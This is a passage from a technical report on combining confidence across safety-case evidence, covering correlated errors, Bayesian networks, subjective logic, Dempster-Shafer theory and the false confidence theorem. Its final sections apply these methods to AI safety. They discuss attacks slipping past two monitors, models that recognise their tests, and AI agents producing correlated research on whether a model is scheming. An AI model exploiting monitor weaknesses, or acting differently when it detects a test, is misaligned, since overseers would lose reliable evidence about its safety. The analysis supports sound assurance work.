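The lists of shared data and tools in the hand-off described earlier would not show this kind of dependence. Two evaluators can have different lists and still overlook the same thing because it is hard to see. An assembler therefore needs to ask what each method is bad at finding, as well as what the methods share. Shared tests may add to the problem. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make each version more reliable while possibly making the versions less diverse. Evaluators who improve their methods on the same known examples could face the same trade-off.

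### A starting belief counted twice

Besides sharing errors in the work itself, two reports can overlap because their authors began with the same opinion. In the unreachable code example, Bloomfield and Rushby combined confidences of 95% from testing and 90% from analysis by multiplying the doubts, which gave 99.5%. But both teams might have been 90% confident before they started, because the same developers had written clean code in the past. If testing then raised the first team's confidence to 95% and the analysis was uninformative, the second team would still report 90%. The combined confidence should then be 95%, but multiplying the doubts counts the second team's original opinion as new evidence and cuts the doubt from 5% to 0.5%.

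The mistake disappears if the teams exchange likelihood ratios, which measure only what each of them learned. Odds make the calculation easy:

final odds = starting odds × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio

A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1. The first team's evidence moved the odds from 9 to 19, a ratio of about 2.1. The second team's evidence left the odds unchanged, so its ratio is 1. The final odds are 9 × 2.1 × 1, or 19 to 1, which is 95% again.

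With a different starting belief, the same two reports would mean something else.

| Both teams' confidence beforehand | Likelihood ratios | Combined confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 and 9 | 99.4% |
| 70% | 8.1 and 3.9 | 98.7% |
| 90% | 2.1 and 1 | 95.0% |

If the teams had started at even odds, 99.5% would have been almost right. An assembler who sees only "95%" and "90%" cannot tell which row applies, and the doubt in the bottom row is more than eight times that in the top row. The hand-off should therefore include the producer's confidence before the test, so that she can work out the ratio even if the producer never calculated it.

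Multiplying two teams' likelihood ratios is correct only if their results are independent once one knows whether the claim is true. If both teams used the same faulty program to score their results, the second ratio is too large, because part of the second result was predictable from the first. The second team would have to estimate how surprising its result was given the first team's result. If one team read the other's report before starting, its starting confidence already includes the other team's evidence, so the assembler must not add that evidence again.

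### One estimate used for two components

Producers may also take a number from the same source. Suppose that a system fails only if two safety components fail together, and that both have the same chance of failure on a demand, which engineers estimated once from a single set of data. Their mean estimate is 0.001, but they are very unsure of it. They describe their belief by a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values, and give it an error factor of 10, meaning that the 95th percentile is ten times the median. They are then 90% confident that the true figure lies between about 0.00004 and 0.004.

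Squaring the average gives one joint failure in a million demands. That would be correct if the engineers knew the rate exactly, or if they had estimated the two components' rates from separate data. But here, if the rate is higher than they think for one component, it is higher for the other too. The chance of a joint failure is the average of the squared rate, which for a lognormal distribution is:

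(average rate)² × *e*^(*s*²), where *s* = ln(10) ÷ 1.645 ≈ 1.40

The second factor is about 7.1, so the expected chance of a joint failure is about seven in a million. With three such components, the expected chance that all fail is about 360 times the simple product. The algebra is the same as Eckhardt and Lee's, with the unknown failure rate in place of the unknown difficulty of an input.

The components in this example share no cable, power supply or other physical link, and they fail independently once the true failure rate is fixed. They are related only because the same uncertain estimate of that rate applies to both. An assembler who runs a simulation should therefore draw one failure rate in each run and use it for both components. If she draws a separate rate for each, the simulation will give the wrong answer of one in a million, however many times she runs it.

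The same mistake could occur in an AI safety case that relies on two monitors to watch a model's actions. If a team used the same staged attacks to estimate how often each monitor misses an attack, and real attacks are harder to detect, both estimates are too low. Multiplying them would then understate the chance that an attack gets past both monitors, even if the monitors work in completely different ways.

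### Two arguments with one assumption

Safety engineers sometimes support a claim with two separate arguments, or legs, so that one can compensate for a weakness in the other. The assessment of Sizewell B's protection system used this approach. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) describes several ways to do it. One leg may be a mathematical proof and the other a statistical test, or one may examine how the developers worked and the other what they built. A simple argument may also back up a complex one. Occasionally both legs use the same evidence but different people analyse it, which protects against mistakes in the analysis but not against flaws in the evidence.

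A second leg is useful because more evidence of the same kind soon stops helping. In Bloomfield and Littlewood's example, a long test without failures leaves a 1% doubt about a claim, assuming that the tests represent real use. If the assessors are only 99% sure of that assumption, and treat the claim as false whenever the assumption is false, the doubt rises to 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01, or about 2%. Further testing can reduce the first term almost to zero, but the total cannot fall below 1%. A different kind of argument that doesn't rely on the assumption might reduce the doubt below 1%.

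How far it does so depends on what the two legs share. If each leg gives 90% confidence and they are independent in the way engineers want components to be, the combined confidence is 99%. Bloomfield and Littlewood think this unlikely in practice. They mention a study of physicists' estimates of constants such as the speed of light, in which over a century of checking by different groups did not prevent overconfidence about accuracy. Some arithmetic shows how much one shared assumption can matter. Let both legs depend on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and let the claim count as unsupported if it is. Each leg then gives 90% overall only if it gives about 94.7% when the assumption holds. With everything else independent, the two legs together give:

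0.95 × (1 − 0.053 × 0.053) ≈ 0.947

The doubt is 5.3%, over five times the 1% it would be if the legs' errors were independent. Nearly all of it comes from the shared assumption, so adding a third leg with the same assumption would hardly change it.

One can also choose a second leg whose weaknesses lie where the first is strong. Bloomfield and Littlewood point out that the two legs could then, in theory, give more confidence than independent ones. This is a better reason for choosing a method than the fact that somebody else carried it out. But to claim the extra confidence, an assessor needs to know where both arguments are weak, and often she does not.

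*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) examines an argument with two legs, a proof and a test, for the claim that a protection system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. It assumes the best possible results, with no failures in testing and a successful proof that the system meets its specification. The proof is worthless if the specification is wrong. The test needs an oracle, the program or person that decides whether each output is correct, and somebody who misunderstood the specification may have built the wrong oracle too. Under one reasonably plausible set of beliefs, using both legs instead of one cut the doubt about the claim to a third.

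Other beliefs produced the opposite result. A second leg that succeeded completely could leave an assessor with less confidence than the first leg alone. This sounds like a mistake in the mathematics, but an invented example shows one way it can happen. Consider 1,000 systems that have all passed their tests:

- For 900 of them, the specification is precise, and all 900 are safe.
- For the other 100, the specification is vague. Of these, 60 are safe and 40 are unsafe, because the testers relied on the same vague specification and missed the problems.

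An assessor who cannot tell which systems have precise specifications and which have vague ones is 96% confident that any given system is safe. Engineers then try to prove that each system meets its specification. Precise specifications are hard to satisfy, so the engineers succeed for only 450 of the 900 systems that have them, all of which are safe. Vague specifications are easier to satisfy, and the engineers succeed for 54 of the 60 safe systems and 32 of the 40 unsafe ones. Of the 536 systems with both a clean test and a successful proof, 504 are safe, so the assessor's confidence in such a system falls to 94%.

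The proof counts in the system's favour if the assessor already knows what kind of specification the system has. But its success is also a sign that the specification is vague, which weakens the test result the assessor had already accepted. Littlewood and Wright do not claim that real experts hold beliefs that lead to such reversals, but their result means that more supporting evidence does not automatically justify higher confidence. Similarly, an AI evaluator who sees a model pass every test might take this as a sign of safety or suspect that the tests are too easy. That suspicion would also make earlier results from similar tests somewhat weaker evidence.

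### Drawing the dependence as a network

Littlewood and Wright did their calculation with a Bayesian network. Each node stands for something uncertain, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second node's probabilities depend on the first. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Software can use these tables to calculate how new information about one node changes the probabilities of all the others.

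Bloomfield and Rushby give a smaller example with four nodes: the specification, the system, the test oracle and the test result. Arrows run from the specification to the system and the oracle, because developers build both from it, and from the system and the oracle to the test result. The specification has a 99% chance of being correct, and the probabilities for the system and the oracle depend on whether it is correct, as follows.

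| | If the specification is correct | If it is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the system is correct | 99% | 50% |
| Chance that the oracle is correct | 95% | 2% |

The chance that the system passes its tests then depends on the system and the oracle.

| | With a correct oracle | With a bad oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct system | 100% | 50% |
| Incorrect system | 5% | 30% |

We can calculate how often an incorrect system passes its tests by counting cases in one million hypothetical projects. The specification is correct in 990,000 of them, and 9,900 of these have an incorrect system. Of those incorrect systems, 9,405 have a correct oracle, and about 470 of them pass. The other 495 have a bad oracle, and about 149 of them pass. The specification is wrong in the remaining 10,000 projects, and 5,000 of these have an incorrect system. Nearly all of those 5,000 systems also have a bad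 oracle, and 1,475 of the 5,000 pass. In total, about 2,094 of the 14,900 incorrect systems pass, or 14%.

Bloomfield and Rushby report 33%, which does not follow from the probabilities they print. Those probabilities also give 99.8% confidence in a system that has passed, not the 99.5% they report. They admit that they "plucked from the air" the numbers in the example, so neither set of results describes real software. The error is a reason to recompute a network's results from its tables before relying on them, because a reader cannot see such a mistake in the diagram.

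The relations between these figures are more informative than their exact values. The oracle is bad in about 6% of all projects, but in 36% of those where the system is incorrect. An assembler who kept the same overall rates but treated the system and the oracle as independent would calculate that only 6.5% of incorrect systems pass, less than half the correct figure. A wrong specification occurs in only one project in 100 but accounts for 70% of the incorrect systems that pass.

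This suggests that checking the specification would help more than further tests. Bloomfield and Rushby add a node for an assessment of whether the specification is testable, and allow testing only if the assessment is favourable. The share of incorrect systems that pass then falls from about 14% to about 8% (recomputed from their tables). They expect a network to be useful mainly for answering such what-if questions, more than for the final probability.

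### Why the argument diagram is not enough

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an automated method that turns a safety case into a Bayesian network, roughly by keeping the boxes and reversing the arrows. They object that the result leaves out the dependence between subclaims, which was the reason for using a network. In the argument for the software example, the claim that the software is correct has three separate subclaims beneath it, that the specification is correct, that the oracle is correct and that the system passed its tests. No arrow joins the specification to the oracle, because an argument diagram records which claims support which, and nobody offers the specification as evidence for the oracle. Someone who knows how the developers built the oracle has to add that arrow to the network.

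In the imaginary company, automatically converting the case would produce a network with one branch for known attacks and another for new ones. The scoring program that both producers used would appear only if somebody had mentioned it in the case. Building a network takes this extra knowledge, so Bloomfield and Rushby use one only for steps that their simpler rules do not fit. Sketching the network, even without numbers, should show which steps these are.

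Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, do derive a network from the argument, but use it only to calculate the lowest confidence that the argument justifies. They leave out the probability that a conclusion is true despite a false premise, to avoid the weakness that Graydon and Holloway had exposed, where an incomplete list of hazards hardly lowered confidence in safety. Before converting a GSN diagram into a network, Nešić and colleagues define what it means for a claim to be true and for evidence to support it, then set rules that the diagram must satisfy.

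They report that the method gives sensible results on Graydon and Holloway's altered examples, but this does not show that the figures match experience with real systems. A conversion that starts from the diagram also misses any shared tool that the diagram omits.

Their reason for ignoring false premises is also questionable. They argue that if a conclusion can be true without one of its premises, the argument contained an irrelevant premise, which is a known fallacy. That is fair for a list of hazards that must all be under control. It fits back-up evidence less well, because engineers who add a second leg are deliberately providing more support than the claim would need if the first leg were sound.

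### When nobody knows how the errors are related

A network requires more judgements than the simple rules do, and an assembler will often have no basis for making them. She can then use the Fréchet bounds. If two teams each report 90% confidence in the same claim, the combined confidence lies between 90%, if their doubts overlap completely, and 100%, if they do not overlap. Assuming independence gives 99%, which is one point in this range and not necessarily the best estimate.

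She should report the range with the assumption behind each end. A midpoint of 95% would look like a finding, but it would only reflect where the two ends fell.

Finding a shared weakness narrows the range. If both teams' figures include the same 5% doubt about the specification, at least that much doubt remains, and the range shrinks to between 90% and 95%. When a claim needs every subclaim, finding a shared weakness raises the minimum. Suppose the assembler in the imaginary company sees a 5% chance that the model recognised its tests, which would make the results on both known and new attacks wrong. If the figures of 0.90 and 0.85 already allow for this, the two doubts overlap by at least 0.05, and the minimum for all three subclaims rises from 0.55 to 0.60.

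If the producers left that possibility out, both their figures would be too high, and the minimum would fall to about 0.51. She cannot tell from the figures whether the producers allowed for it, so she has to ask them both.

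## Methods that keep missing knowledge separate from probability

Suppose two teams each report a 50% chance that a monitoring program will catch the next attack by an AI model. The first team staged 100 attacks, and the program caught 50. The second team staged none and chose 50% because it had no reason to think either result more likely. An assembler who receives only the two figures cannot tell which one is based on tests. But if the program then catches ten staged attacks in a row, the first team's estimate should rise only to about 54%, while the second team's could reasonably rise to about 92%.

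Some researchers want the hand-off and the calculation to keep missing knowledge separate from probability. Most of their methods replace the single probability with several numbers, and one uses no numbers.

### Subjective logic

Jøsang's *Subjective Logic* (2013) describes a system in which an assessor states an *opinion* made up of four numbers:

- belief, the support for the claim being true
- disbelief, the support for its being false
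- uncertainty, the part that the evidence leaves open
- the base rate, which is the probability the assessor would give the claim without any evidence

The first three always add up to 1. If *r* observations favour the claim and *s* count against it, they are:

belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

The 2 is a conventional weight for the starting belief, and a larger value would make uncertainty fall more slowly. To recover a single probability, the assessor divides the uncertainty according to the base rate:

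expected value = belief + base rate × uncertainty

The first team's opinion is therefore 0.49 belief, 0.49 disbelief and 0.02 uncertainty, while the second team's is all uncertainty. With a base rate of 0.5, both opinions still have an expected value of 0.5, but the assembler can now see that they differ in uncertainty.

The less evidence there is, the more the base rate matters. A doctor who knows nothing about a new patient should estimate the chance of a particular infection from population statistics, which normally give a much lower figure than a default of 50%. Nobody has such statistics for claims about frontier AI, so the base rate there is also a matter of judgement.

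Each opinion corresponds to a beta distribution, a standard probability distribution for an unknown rate. The opinion is mainly a shorter way to write that distribution, and a statistician could get the same result by handing over the distribution itself. When an opinion comes from counts, its "uncertainty" is narrower than the name suggests, because it depends only on the number of observations. After 1,000 staged attacks it is 0.002, even if real attackers would behave quite differently.

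### A safety contract for traffic signs

Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, applied subjective logic to a contract of assumptions and guarantees. Their example is a program that drives a car on the highway and must return control to the driver at roadworks, so it must not miss construction signs. The contract assumes that the camera works properly and that the weather is within the specified range. Confidence in the top claim then depends on three opinions:

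- The assumptions hold.
- If they hold, the program recognises the signs.
- If they do not hold, the car is still safe because it detects the problem and switches the program off.

For the second opinion, the researchers trained an image-recognition model, which found 500 of 510 construction signs. They had no measurements for the assumptions, so they converted the verbal judgement "very likely true with high confidence" into numbers. They supposed nobody knew anything about the switch-off. The last column of the table gives the lower end of a 95% interval.

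| Opinion | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected value | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assumptions hold | 0.874 | 0.051 | 0.075 | 0.911 | 0.78 |
| Safe if they hold | 0.977 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.979 | 0.964 |
| Safe if they do not hold | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Top claim | 0.890 | 0.018 | 0.092 | 0.98 | 0.896 |

Here the general formula for this kind of deduction reduces to a weighted average. The second row's weight is the expected value of the assumptions, 0.911, and the third row gets the remaining 0.089. The uncertainty in the top claim is 0.911 × 0.004 + 0.089 × 1, or about 0.092. Nearly all of it comes from not knowing what the car does when the assumptions fail.

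The expected value of 0.98 in the last row cannot be right if the other rows are. It is as high as the figure for a car whose assumptions certainly hold, but here the assumptions might fail, and nobody knows what would happen then. The weighted average of the expected values is 0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5, or about 0.94. Herd and colleagues would get 0.98 only with a base rate of about 0.98 for the top claim, but their other rows use 0.5. With 0.5 throughout, the lower bound is about 0.80 instead of 0.896.

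The method can guide further work by showing how much each possible test would reduce uncertainty, which a single probability for the top claim would not show. Suppose engineers test the switch-off in 50 cases of bad weather or camera faults, and it works in 45. The expected value of the top claim rises from 0.94 to 0.97, and its uncertainty falls from 0.092 to about 0.013. If they instead test ten times as many signs with the same success rate, the uncertainty falls only to 0.089.

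The example also confuses a rate with confidence in a claim. The claim is that the program recognises *each* construction sign. The program missed ten, so the claim is false as written, yet the example assigns it a belief of 0.977, which describes the chance of recognising the next sign. A claim about the rate would avoid this problem. With the same test results and no strong opinion beforehand, an assessor could be more than 99.9% confident that the program recognises over 95% of such signs, but less than 50% confident that it recognises over 98%.

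*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to entire GSN diagrams. Every goal, piece of evidence and step between them gets an opinion. In the paper's example, each step has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 when what supports it is true. Even if all the evidence is certain, the top goal has an uncertainty of 0.14, which comes entirely from the steps. An assembler who put numbers only on the evidence would miss this uncertainty. But an assessor has to supply two opinions for every step, and the paper cites a study in which practitioners' main concern about such methods was the extra effort combined with poor guidance.

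The calculation also requires the assessor to know what the sources share. Combining two independent opinions about the same claim amounts to adding their counts. Suppose two teams each report 57 successes and 3 failures, which gives each an uncertainty of 0.032. If their runs were separate, the combined uncertainty is 0.016. If both teams counted the same 60 runs, it should stay at 0.032, which is the result of a different rule that averages the counts. If they shared 30 of the runs, there were 90 in all and the uncertainty should be 0.022, which neither rule gives. Herd and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that independence often fails in practice, for example when several measurements use the same dataset or AI model, and leave a systematic treatment for later.

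### Dempster-Shafer theory

Subjective logic grew out of a theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed in a 1976 book. The theory lets an assessor assign weight, called mass, to a set of possible answers without dividing it among them. Suppose an AI assistant attacked an outside system because of its training data, a faulty tool or a malicious user. The logs are evidence that no user was involved, but they don't help an investigator choose between the other two causes. The investigator might put a mass of 0.7 on "training data or tool" and the remaining 0.3 on the set of all three causes.

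*Belief* in an answer is the total mass that implies it, and *plausibility* is the total mass compatible with it. Here, belief that the cause was the training data is 0, because no mass is assigned to that cause alone, but its plausibility is 1. For the user as the cause, belief is 0 and plausibility is 0.3. With ordinary probabilities, the investigator would have to split the 0.7 between the training data and the tool, and a reader might mistake an even split for a finding that the two were equally likely.

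Dempster's rule combines two bodies of evidence. It pairs each set from the first with each set from the second, multiplies their masses and assigns the product to the answers the two sets share. If they share no answers, the product measures conflict between the two bodies of evidence. The rule discards these products and scales up the rest so that they add to 1.

The scaling can produce strange results, as Lotfi Zadeh argued in the 1980s with an example about two doctors. In the AI assistant case, suppose one investigator assigns 0.99 to the training data and 0.01 to a user, while another assigns 0.99 to the tool and 0.01 to a user. The user is the only answer they share, and multiplying their two values for it gives 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 and scales the 0.0001 up to 1. It therefore treats a user as certainly responsible, although both investigators thought this very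 unlikely.

The rule can be defended. The first investigator gave the tool no mass, and so declared it impossible, and the second did the same with the training data. If both are completely reliable, the user is the only cause left. The result changes if each admits a little doubt, for example by putting 0.97 on their preferred cause, 0.01 on the user and 0.02 on the set of all three. The training data and the tool then get about 0.49 each, and the user gets about 0.01. The conflict is still 0.96, but an assembler who sees only the scaled result will not know this. She should also ask for the amount of conflict, because two producers who disagree this much have probably made a mistake somewhere.

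Dempster's rule also assumes that the bodies of evidence are distinct. If an assembler enters one report twice, with a mass of 0.6 on a claim and 0.4 undecided, the mass on the claim rises to 0.84. *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2007) introduces a "cautious rule" for reliable sources that may overlap. Under this rule, combining a report with itself leaves the mass at 0.6. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* (Cattaneo) proposes choosing the combination with the least conflict when the sources' independence is in doubt. These rules protect against counting evidence twice, but someone still has to decide when to use them, because the cautious rule wastes some of the evidence if the sources are independent.

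### From expert judgements to the top claim

*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaâniche, 2015) uses a simple version of the theory. It assigns part of the mass to the claim and none to its negation, and leaves the rest undecided. This avoids Zadeh's problem because no two pieces of evidence can conflict. It also means that no evidence can count against a claim, which is a serious restriction for a method meant to find weaknesses.

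*Confidence assessment in safety argument structure* (Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet, 2024) writes the steps of a GSN argument as logical formulas, such as "if the test result is valid, the claim is true". It attaches masses to both the premises and the formulas, and works out what they imply for the conclusion. For example, if a mass of 0.9 supports the test result, a mass of 0.8 supports the step from the result to the claim, and the two are independent, the belief in the claim is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The other 0.28 supports neither the claim nor its negation, because an invalid test result doesn't show that the system is dangerous. Mass would count against the claim only if there were also reason to think that the claim is false whenever the premise is.

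The method covers arguments that have one premise, those that need all their premises, those that need only one of several, and mixtures of these. Experts provide the inputs, and a further procedure converts their answers into numbers. They must judge how far each premise alone supports the conclusion and how far the premises support it together. This makes the reasoning easier to inspect but requires more judgements.

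The numbers can also look more exact than the answers behind them. *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions* criticises numerical methods for often encoding experts' verbal judgements naively. The traffic-sign example has this weakness, since it turns "very likely true with high confidence" into a belief of 0.874. Idmessaoud and colleagues therefore also offer a version that propagates ranked categories instead of numbers.

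Bloomfield and Rushby object more broadly that theories of evidence are a poor fit for the inner steps of an argument. At the bottom of a safety case, the assessor weighs observations for and against a claim. Higher up, she asks whether one claim follows from others, and usually has no observations to count. She can still write down a belief and an uncertainty for the step, but a reviewer would probably learn more if she stated the doubt in a sideclaim. The objection is weaker when the aim is only to keep the uncertainty at the bottom visible at the top.

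The assembler in the imaginary company could use the theory for that purpose. Suppose the three producers divide their figures, and the outside evaluator leaves 0.30 undecided because only two specialists tried the model, and only for an afternoon.

| Subclaim | Belief | Disbelief | Undecided | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| New attacks | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
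| Attacks outside the task | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

If the subclaims are independent, she can multiply the beliefs to get 0.46 and the plausibilities to get 0.78, which replaces her earlier product of 0.612 with a range between the two. If twelve specialists had worked for six weeks, the evaluator might have reported 0.84 belief, 0.14 disbelief and 0.02 undecided, which has the same expected value of 0.85. The range would then be 0.55 to 0.67, so most of the first range's width came from the short test.

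The range does not account for her uncertainty about how the doubts are related. If she knows nothing about that, she has to apply the Fréchet bounds to the beliefs and plausibilities, which widens the range to between 0.33 and 0.85.

### True, false or uncertain

Hafver and colleagues object to all these numbers for the reason given earlier, that a number does not reveal how somebody assigned it. They classify every claim as true, false or uncertain. A claim without further claims beneath it counts as true or false only if the knowledge about it is strong, which requires all of the following:

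- The evidence consistently points one way, there is enough of it, it is representative, and people have looked for evidence against it.
- Its interpretation is clear and uncontroversial, and people have searched for biases and hidden assumptions.
- The source is trusted and has no conflict of interest, or a trusted party without such a conflict has checked the evidence.
- The method is an established one, correctly applied, or independent experts have approved it.

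If the knowledge is weaker, the assessor may still adopt the claim as an assumption, provided somebody can enforce it, or detect when it fails and respond. Otherwise the claim is uncertain.

These values move up the argument by ordinary logic with a third value added. A claim that needs all its subclaims is false if any of them is false, and uncertain if none is false but at least one is uncertain. The new element is the rule for a step's justification, which does the job of the sideclaim:

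| Subclaims together | Justification true | Justification uncertain or false |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | Uncertain |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| False | False | Uncertain |

A false justification makes the claim uncertain rather than false. In the earlier crack-detection example, the result of the photograph test counts as true, but the step from that result to the top claim needs the justification that experts do as well with photographs as in person. The assessors treat it as an assumption that the photographs cover at least the areas an expert would have inspected up close, because they can check this. But the defeater, that experts may find more cracks in person, is uncertain, so the justification and the top claim are uncertain too. The assessors therefore know to investigate next whether experts find more cracks in person.

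The rule in the last row of the table is correct only if the justification shows both that the top claim follows from the subclaims and that it cannot be true without them. In the imaginary company, the subclaim about known attacks could be false while the release was still safe, because the safeguards might block the model's help. The rule would then wrongly mark the top claim false.

A single uncertain claim can block the conclusion of a whole case. Hafver and colleagues regard this as a strength, and think assessors should refine an argument until no uncertainties remain before anyone accepts it. This may be practical for a photograph of a crack. But a frontier AI developer may be unable to settle whether a model recognises tests, so every case could come out as "uncertain". Decision-makers would then have no way to tell a nearly complete case from a poor one.

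The method can also be too lenient. When slightly doubtful claims pass as true, their doubts do not add up, however many such claims there are. Jøsang makes a similar objection to three-valued logic in general. It classifies one coin landing heads as uncertain, and it does the same for a thousand coins all landing heads, though this is practically impossible.

Hafver and colleagues mention a numerical version that would show which uncertainties matter most:

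P(claim) = P(subclaims) × P(justification) + 0.5 × (1 − P(justification))

This calculation gives 0.94 with 0.979 for the subclaims and 0.911 for the justification. The corrected traffic-sign result is the same because both calculations use 0.5 when the justification or assumption fails. They advise against using this calculation because its figures would suggest more precision than the knowledge supports. It will be hard to tell whether false precision or having no measure of the remaining doubt is worse for assessors until somebody tries the three-valued method on real cases.

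Dependence causes fewer problems here than with Dempster's rule, because two weak pieces of evidence can never combine into a strong one. It can still mislead the assessor when she rates the evidence at the bottom of the argument. If two evaluators agree because they used the same faulty scoring program, the evidence will seem consistent and independently checked, and she may classify the knowledge as strong.

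### Confidence from poor data

The false confidence theorem is the strongest mathematical reply to anyone who prefers ordinary probability and considers these methods an unnecessary complication. Michael Balch, Ryan Martin and Scott Ferson published it in 2019 in a paper on satellite collisions.

Suppose two satellites will collide if their centres pass within 10 metres of each other. Operators estimate where one will pass relative to the other, with some error in each of two directions. Let the estimate be the worst possible, a direct hit. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, and the operators had no earlier information about the positions, the calculated probability of a collision is:

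1 − *e*^(−10²/(2*s*²))

| Tracking error *s* | Probability of collision | Probability of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 metres | 86% | 14% |
| 100 metres | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 metres | 0.005% | 99.995% |

Worse tracking makes the satellites appear safer. With poor data, the probability spreads over a wide area, and very little of it falls within the 10 metres that count as a collision. The probability of a miss then rises, because the two probabilities must add to 1. But the satellites are no further apart, and the operators just know less about where they are.

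Now suppose the satellites really are going to collide. With an error of 1,000 metres, the calculated probability of a collision is never above 0.005%, wherever the estimate falls. Operators who used this calculation would be at least 99.995% confident of a miss before every collision. The theorem shows that whenever somebody turns data into ordinary probabilities over a continuous range of possibilities, some false statements will almost always receive high confidence.

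The calculation's figures are correct on average if the satellites' true positions are spread as evenly as it assumes. Only about one in 20,000 pairs with such an estimate will then collide. An insurer covering thousands of satellites may care most about that average. Someone approving one dangerous system also needs to know how often the method would approve it if it were unsafe. In this example, it always would. The assurance comes almost entirely from the prior belief that a small target is hard to hit. A safety case could have the same weakness if the dangerous behaviour is a narrow possibility and the tests are too crude to find it.

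Martin and Chuanhai Liu proposed a stricter standard, under which a false statement may receive 95% confidence at most 5% of the time, and likewise for every other level. Ordinary probabilities cannot meet this standard for all statements, but a method that leaves some belief undecided can. The operators could draw a circle around the estimated position that has a 95% chance of containing the true one, with a radius of about 2.45 times the tracking error. They would claim 95% confidence in a miss only if the whole circle lay outside the collision zone. With a tracking error of 1,000 metres and an estimated direct hit, they would have to report that they do not know whether there will be a collision. The drawback is that they would move satellites, or pay for better tracking, in many cases where there would have been no collision.

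A method does not meet the standard just by having a place for uncertainty. Subjective logic relies on a beta distribution, which is an ordinary probability distribution, so the theorem applies to statements about the rate that distribution describes. An assembler who converts an opinion into its expected value also splits the undecided part between "true" and "false".

The circle is reliable only if the operators know how the errors in their readings are related. Averaging 100 radar readings with independent errors of 1,000 metres reduces the error to 100 metres and the circle's radius to 245 metres. But if the radar is badly aligned, so that every reading is off by the same 500 metres, averaging does not reduce that error, and the circle will usually miss the true position.

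## Evidence produced or combined by AI models

Research by AI agents can have the same problem as the badly aligned radar. A company can run hundreds of copies of one model, have each carry out an experiment and write it up, and get hundreds of results that are all wrong in the same direction. Averaging them would not remove the error, and their number would make the conclusion look well supported.

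Under one leading proposal for making very capable AI safe, each generation of AI agents would do much of the work of finding out whether the next is safe, and people would hand over more of this work as the agents improved. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this plan could lead a developer to release a dangerous model while very confident that it is safe, even if no agent tries to deceive anyone. Its four authors work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body.

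Their paper is about the *overall safety assessment*, meaning any document or judgement that combines the evidence into one verdict on a model's safety, whether or not it is written as a safety case. They have in mind a verdict that gives the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective).

### Correct results and a wrong verdict

Researchers cannot safely give a powerful model the chance to cause serious harm to see whether it would, so they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. Somebody then has to judge what the results imply about the powerful model. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", because it has no clear criterion of success and people judge the answers in systematically flawed ways. In most sciences, later experiments expose such misjudgements, but the first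 clear sign of a misjudgement about a dangerous model could be the harm it causes.

A misjudgement of this kind can make a single result wrong, but an assessment can also fail when every result is correct within its stated uncertainty. For example, ten papers may each correctly report 20% uncertainty, but whoever combines them will be far too confident in the verdict if they treat related uncertainties as independent.

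Doubts about separate pieces of evidence can be related because of the agents, the reviewers or the research process. Copies of an agent have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and agents trained with the same automatic scoring system inherit its biases. Human reviewers share blind spots, so they tend to miss the same kinds of mistakes. Papers may also rely on the same assumptions, methods or concepts, whoever wrote them.

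Some of these connections are easy to find, such as when two papers use the same technique to inspect a model's internals. Others appear only when circumstances change. For example, if a new model learned to influence its own training, the arguments in all the papers that had ruled this out would fail at the same time.

Comparing papers two at a time can miss connections between their errors. Suppose three papers each have a 50% chance of being wrong, and four situations are equally likely: only the first is wrong, only the second, only the third, or all three. Any two papers are then wrong together 25% of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent. But all three are wrong together 25% of the time, twice the 12.5% expected if the errors were independent.

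### Ten papers with one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers by AI agents, each with evidence that a new model is not scheming. Together they make scheming look very unlikely, until somebody notices that all ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. The example has no numbers, but it is easy to supply some. If each paper leaves a doubt of 20%, multiplying the doubts gives:

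0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001, or one in ten million

Now suppose the shared theory has a 5% chance of being false, and that if it is false, the papers provide no evidence and the doubt returns to 50%. However many papers the agents add, the doubt cannot fall below:

0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5%

This is about 240,000 times the first figure. If each paper's 20% already includes the doubt about the theory, the first four papers reduce the combined doubt to 2.6%, and the other six reduce it only to 2.5%. Research that halved the chance of the theory being false would halve the remaining doubt, a larger reduction than any number of further papers that assume the theory could achieve.

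Even without a shared theory, a doubt of one in ten million is too low if each paper's 20% doubt includes the same starting belief. If the agents had started out 70% confident, ten independent papers would leave a doubt of about one in 500.

### Why AI research might be harder to check

Human researchers also share assumptions and make related mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI agents. Training rewards an agent for work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that survive are mostly ones that human judges miss. Agents also make mistakes that no human researcher would, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could infer the test's purpose from the name.

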